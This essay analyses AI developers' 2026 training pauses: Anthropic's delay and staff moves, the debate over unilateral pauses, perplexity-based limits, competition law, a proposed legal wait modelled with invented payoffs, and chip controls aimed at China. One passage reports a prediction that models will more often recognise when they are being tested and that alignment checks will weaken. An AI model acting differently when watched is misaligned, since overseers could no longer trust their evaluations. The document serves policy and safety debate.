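Moving staff may slow Anthropic more in the long run than delaying its next model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is transferring more than 100 others. They have helped find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If they stay in their new jobs after January, the slowdown will last longer than the delay.

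The 15.9 per cent rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the essay is poor evidence that investors saw the delay as harmless. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track them had to buy it. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus more than a month earlier.

### Who slowed because a rival had

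In their announcements, neither company gave a rival's pause as the reason for its own. OpenAI paused twice, both times after its own models had caused trouble. Its September pause came less than two weeks after Amodei's call, which may have made the pause easier to defend, but Anthropic had not yet postponed a major training run, so OpenAI could not have been matching one.

Anthropic's delay is harder to classify because the company says it had no incident of its own to respond to. It made the decision before 26 October and may have made it after OpenAI stopped in September. Waiting would have put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage while one of its closest rivals had also stopped. But Amodei had given the Hugging Face break-in and the speed of progress as his reasons for slowing down. If the break-in prompted the delay, Anthropic was responding to a rival's accident, which would have been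 just as alarming if OpenAI had never paused. The break-in had also led OpenAI to pause in August, so both companies may have been reacting to a common shock.

Google kept releasing models, including four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. These releases don't show that Google sped up to exploit the pauses, because the first came before Anthropic had disclosed its delay and the last came only 23 days after the disclosure, too soon for Google to have built a model in response. Shapira recounts in *Special Report* that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January that he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined. Two companies slowing down for a few weeks did not meet that condition.

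Chinese developers also kept their pace, releasing new downloadable models nearly every month of 2026. On 4 November, Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. Musk had agreed with Amodei, but xAI is not known to have paused anything.

It is too early to say who gained from the training pauses. A model whose pretraining slips from November to January reaches customers later in 2027, so the delay could not have cost Anthropic any sales by early December. In the meantime, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Holds on finished models can affect sales sooner. GPT-6.1 Astra would have competed with Gemini 4 that autumn, so Google may already have won some customers because OpenAI shelved Astra.

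### The dispute over stopping alone

Some people think these companies should go further and stop, whatever their rivals do. The writer Scott Alexander calls this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and criticised it in an autumn essay, *Against SURA*. Under the essay's definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if the race continues without them, their employees should quit, and countries should restrict AI on their own.

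Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. He doubts it will happen, so he wants careful companies to be ready for Plan C. Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Careful companies would first widen their lead over careless ones. When AI was about to become dangerously powerful, they would pause together, put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it just before the others caught up. A careful company that stopped today would have no lead to use at that point.

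Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacked a weak version of the proposal for a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that one leading company announce a halt to its frontier training, on terms that suit its own organisation. The company would move its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and it would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause.

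A constructed example shows how much difference that limit makes. Suppose a company is four months ahead, values each month of lead at 1, and values a joint pause at 5. If it tries a pause and nobody follows, it loses one month of lead, so it should try the pause if the chance that others follow is above 17 per cent. If it instead stayed stopped until its lead was gone, it would risk 4 for the same gain and would need a 44 per cent chance. Safety work done during the trial has value even if nobody follows. If that work is worth half a month of lead, the trial needs only a 9 per cent chance.

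Much of the disagreement depends on how large a lead anyone has. Alexander told his critic Oliver Habryka that a really good version of Plan C would have at least a 90 per cent chance of working. Habryka thought it was wild to expect a lead of 6 to 12 months to produce a solution to alignment. Amodei estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by about that much at most, and their leads over one another are much smaller. No American company could therefore use such a lead to pause alone, because other American companies would pass it first if it stopped for six months.

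Plan C therefore also needs a joint pause, which Alexander accepts. In a reply to Buterin, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his second choice, after a worldwide pause, is a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies. A trial pause now would help those companies find out whether they can reach such an agreement. This supports Mowshowitz's view that many of the actions Alexander criticises could help both plans, although Mowshowitz agrees that extreme versions could hurt Plan C.

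A rival also has to believe that the front-runner will stop when the time comes. Buterin argues that Plan C is in practice the same as racing to win. Every company can think of itself as the careful one, and rivals cannot tell whether a company wants a lead to use for safety or just wants to be ahead. The front-runner would also have the most to gain from breaking its promise to stop just when it was supposed to keep it, because the most powerful model yet would be within reach. A company that has already paused once, when less was at stake, has given its rivals at least some evidence that it would pause again.

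Irving argues that a conditional agreement can be harder for a company than simply pausing, because the company must promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why. His own proposal has a similar weakness, since the company must decide at the end whether others have paused. Publishing a date on which it will resume unless named rivals have stopped by then would make that decision easier. Those rivals would also know exactly what they would lose by carrying on.

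Anthropic's delay does not test Irving's idea. Like his pause, it is limited and moves staff to safety work. But it ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress, whether or not Google or OpenAI has slowed down, so rivals get the same benefit from the delay whatever they do.

The value of stopping also depends on what a company can do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little from the models of that time about the dangers of later ones. He considers today's models far more informative. Alexander's supporters could extend this argument and propose saving the time until models are more informative still. Plan C also relies on AI doing much of the alignment research near the end, so a month's pause then could achieve more than one now.

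But researchers may also find it harder to trust that help. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts that the main current methods of checking alignment will get worse as models improve, and that models will more often recognise when they are being tested. A later pause would give researchers more capable assistants but weaker ways of checking their work. If the checks fail completely, the extra capability is of little use for safety, which is a reason to take at least part of the pause earlier.

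The critics also object to Alexander's position on moral grounds. Mowshowitz rejects the argument that a company may build something that could kill everyone because somebody else would build it otherwise. This objection has force even if stopping alone changes no rival's behaviour, so it is not evidence that a rival would follow. He also thinks it plainly works for employees to resign and raise the alarm. Resignations draw public attention, though they may also leave a careful company with fewer people to argue for a pause from inside.

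### Whether outsiders can check a pause

Anthropic's delay is hard to verify because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches makes this objection and adds that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. A rival could suspect that the company missed its November date for ordinary technical reasons and then described the delay as restraint. The prospectus is better evidence than a blog post because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but it does not show when training would otherwise have begun.

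During the 14-day wait, Anthropic may use a new model for alignment and security research, but not to make future models more capable. This rule has a similar problem, because the same experiment can serve both purposes. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but does not say that anyone will check that Anthropic observes the wait or publish a record of how it used the model. Evaluators already working inside the company could do both if Anthropic gave them the records and let them report the result.

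Companies also need a common measure if they are to stop at the same point. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that all developers commit to not crossing certain limits until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's main test, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, the geometric average of the probabilities that the models gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

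OpenAI says that publishing these scores gives competitors a clearer view of its position. Other companies could copy this small first move without slowing down. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure. But OpenAI calculates the scores on its own internal code, so others cannot reproduce them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the head of Microsoft's AI division objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

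Perplexity also fails to capture some of the most important progress. Pachocki concedes that training a model to reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 could do far more. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's perplexity might have allowed nearly all of that progress. The proposal also doesn't specify who would verify compliance or exactly what developers must achieve before they may go further, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

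### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement not to train new models could count as one. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A safety motive may not protect the companies. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the defence that price competition would endanger public safety.

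A company can still pause by itself, and a rival can still decide independently to do the same, which gives the kind of pause Irving describes a practical advantage over a negotiated one. The legal position is less clear if the first company announces that it will resume unless a named rival stops, since a court might treat that as an invitation to a deal. Lawyers could therefore object most to the condition that gives rivals a reason to pause too.

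OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed different ways around this problem. OpenAI wants developers to agree on common standards, and Altman argues that the White House accord already commits them to work on such standards. But a voluntary accord does not by itself exempt anyone from competition law. Anthropic wants Congress to set the pace, so that each company would be obeying the law and none would have to make an agreement with a competitor.

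### How a legal wait would change a rival's choice

Amodei wants Congress to require developers to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, which would give people time to study the model. Developers could continue training and selling models in the meantime.

Suppose a new model lets researchers work one and a half times as fast as the old one. If a company must wait 75 days, it spends that time doing work it could have done in 50 days with the new model, so it loses 25 days in each generation. Under the same assumption, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait made it lose fewer than five days.

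Suppose that a 25-day advantage adds 10 to the payoff of the company that gains it and subtracts 10 from the other's. Each company's wait adds 4 to both payoffs because it makes an accident less likely. The table shows a follower's payoffs under these invented numbers. In the last row, a follower that skips the wait has a 20 per cent chance of being caught. If it is caught, the authorities block a release worth 40 to it, so the expected penalty is 8.

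| Follower's choice | First mover waits | First mover does not wait |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | −6 |
| Skip the wait, with no law | 14 | 0 |
| Skip the wait, with the law | 6 | −8 |

Without a law, the follower gains 6 by skipping the wait whatever the first mover does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. With the law, it does better by waiting either way. The first mover can foresee this, so it no longer has to risk 6 in the hope that the follower will copy it. The law works only if the authorities can detect violations. With the same penalty, a follower with less than a 15 per cent chance of being caught would skip the wait.

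The temptation to skip the wait grows as AI contributes more to research. If the new model made researchers three times as fast, a 75-day wait would set a developer back 50 days instead of 25, and the authorities would need a larger penalty or better detection. But the wait would also matter more. If a model could design and train its successor almost at once, a 14-day wait would allow about 26 generations a year, while 60 to 90 days would allow four to six.

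The wording of the law could favour companies that are behind. Anthropic applies its own 14-day wait only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied that rule, the leader would have to wait after each advance, but a company that only caught up with it could use its new model immediately. That company could legally gain 25 days on the leader in each generation. Congress could prevent this by comparing each model with the same company's previous one.

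Other critics worry about who would control the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that large developers with large legal teams would shape them and keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small firms. But a company trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for tests and evaluators from a much smaller budget than Anthropic's. Amodei also proposes letting the authorities block the training or use of a model whose safeguards do not match its capabilities, so the law's effects would depend heavily on how well they judged the danger.

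Anthropic had asked for less in private. Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. Tech Trenches says that under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although an Anthropic official soon said the company would revise that part. In November, Amodei argued that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law. He may have changed his mind under criticism, but a rival deciding whether to prepare for a wait required by law would want to see that change in a bill Anthropic was promoting.

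### The fear of losing to China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. President Trump has expressed the fear of falling behind, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the example above, a Chinese company that used each new model immediately would gain 25 days on its American competitors in every generation. A six-month American lead would last about seven generations, or less than two years at four generations a year. It would disappear sooner if AI sped up research more than the example assumes.

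Amodei shares some of this concern. He rejects a complete stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But according to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills to tighten controls on advanced chips. If such controls slowed Chinese developers as much as the wait slowed American ones, the American lead would stay the same. The controls might also persuade China that the United States cared more about winning the race than making it safer, which would make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

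Alexander answers that China would have to pause too. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, presents an imagined debate in which the supporter of a pause says both countries would slow the training of new models while people kept using existing ones. The supporter admits that China might refuse or secretly cheat. For this reason, the forecasting group AI Futures Project's plan, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), relies on a joint system of AI regulation with China.

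Such a system would need some way to detect cheating. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, says in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that nobody yet has the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped. He also thinks a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly, but only after an AI accident has killed many people.

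More than two dozen researchers have proposed a pause of about ten years in making chips that can train frontier models, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would instead make chips that run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. A few companies dominate much of the chip supply chain, so inspectors would have fewer places to watch than if they had to monitor every developer. But governments would still have to account for the training chips already in data centres, and China would have to trust that the United States was not still using some of its own.
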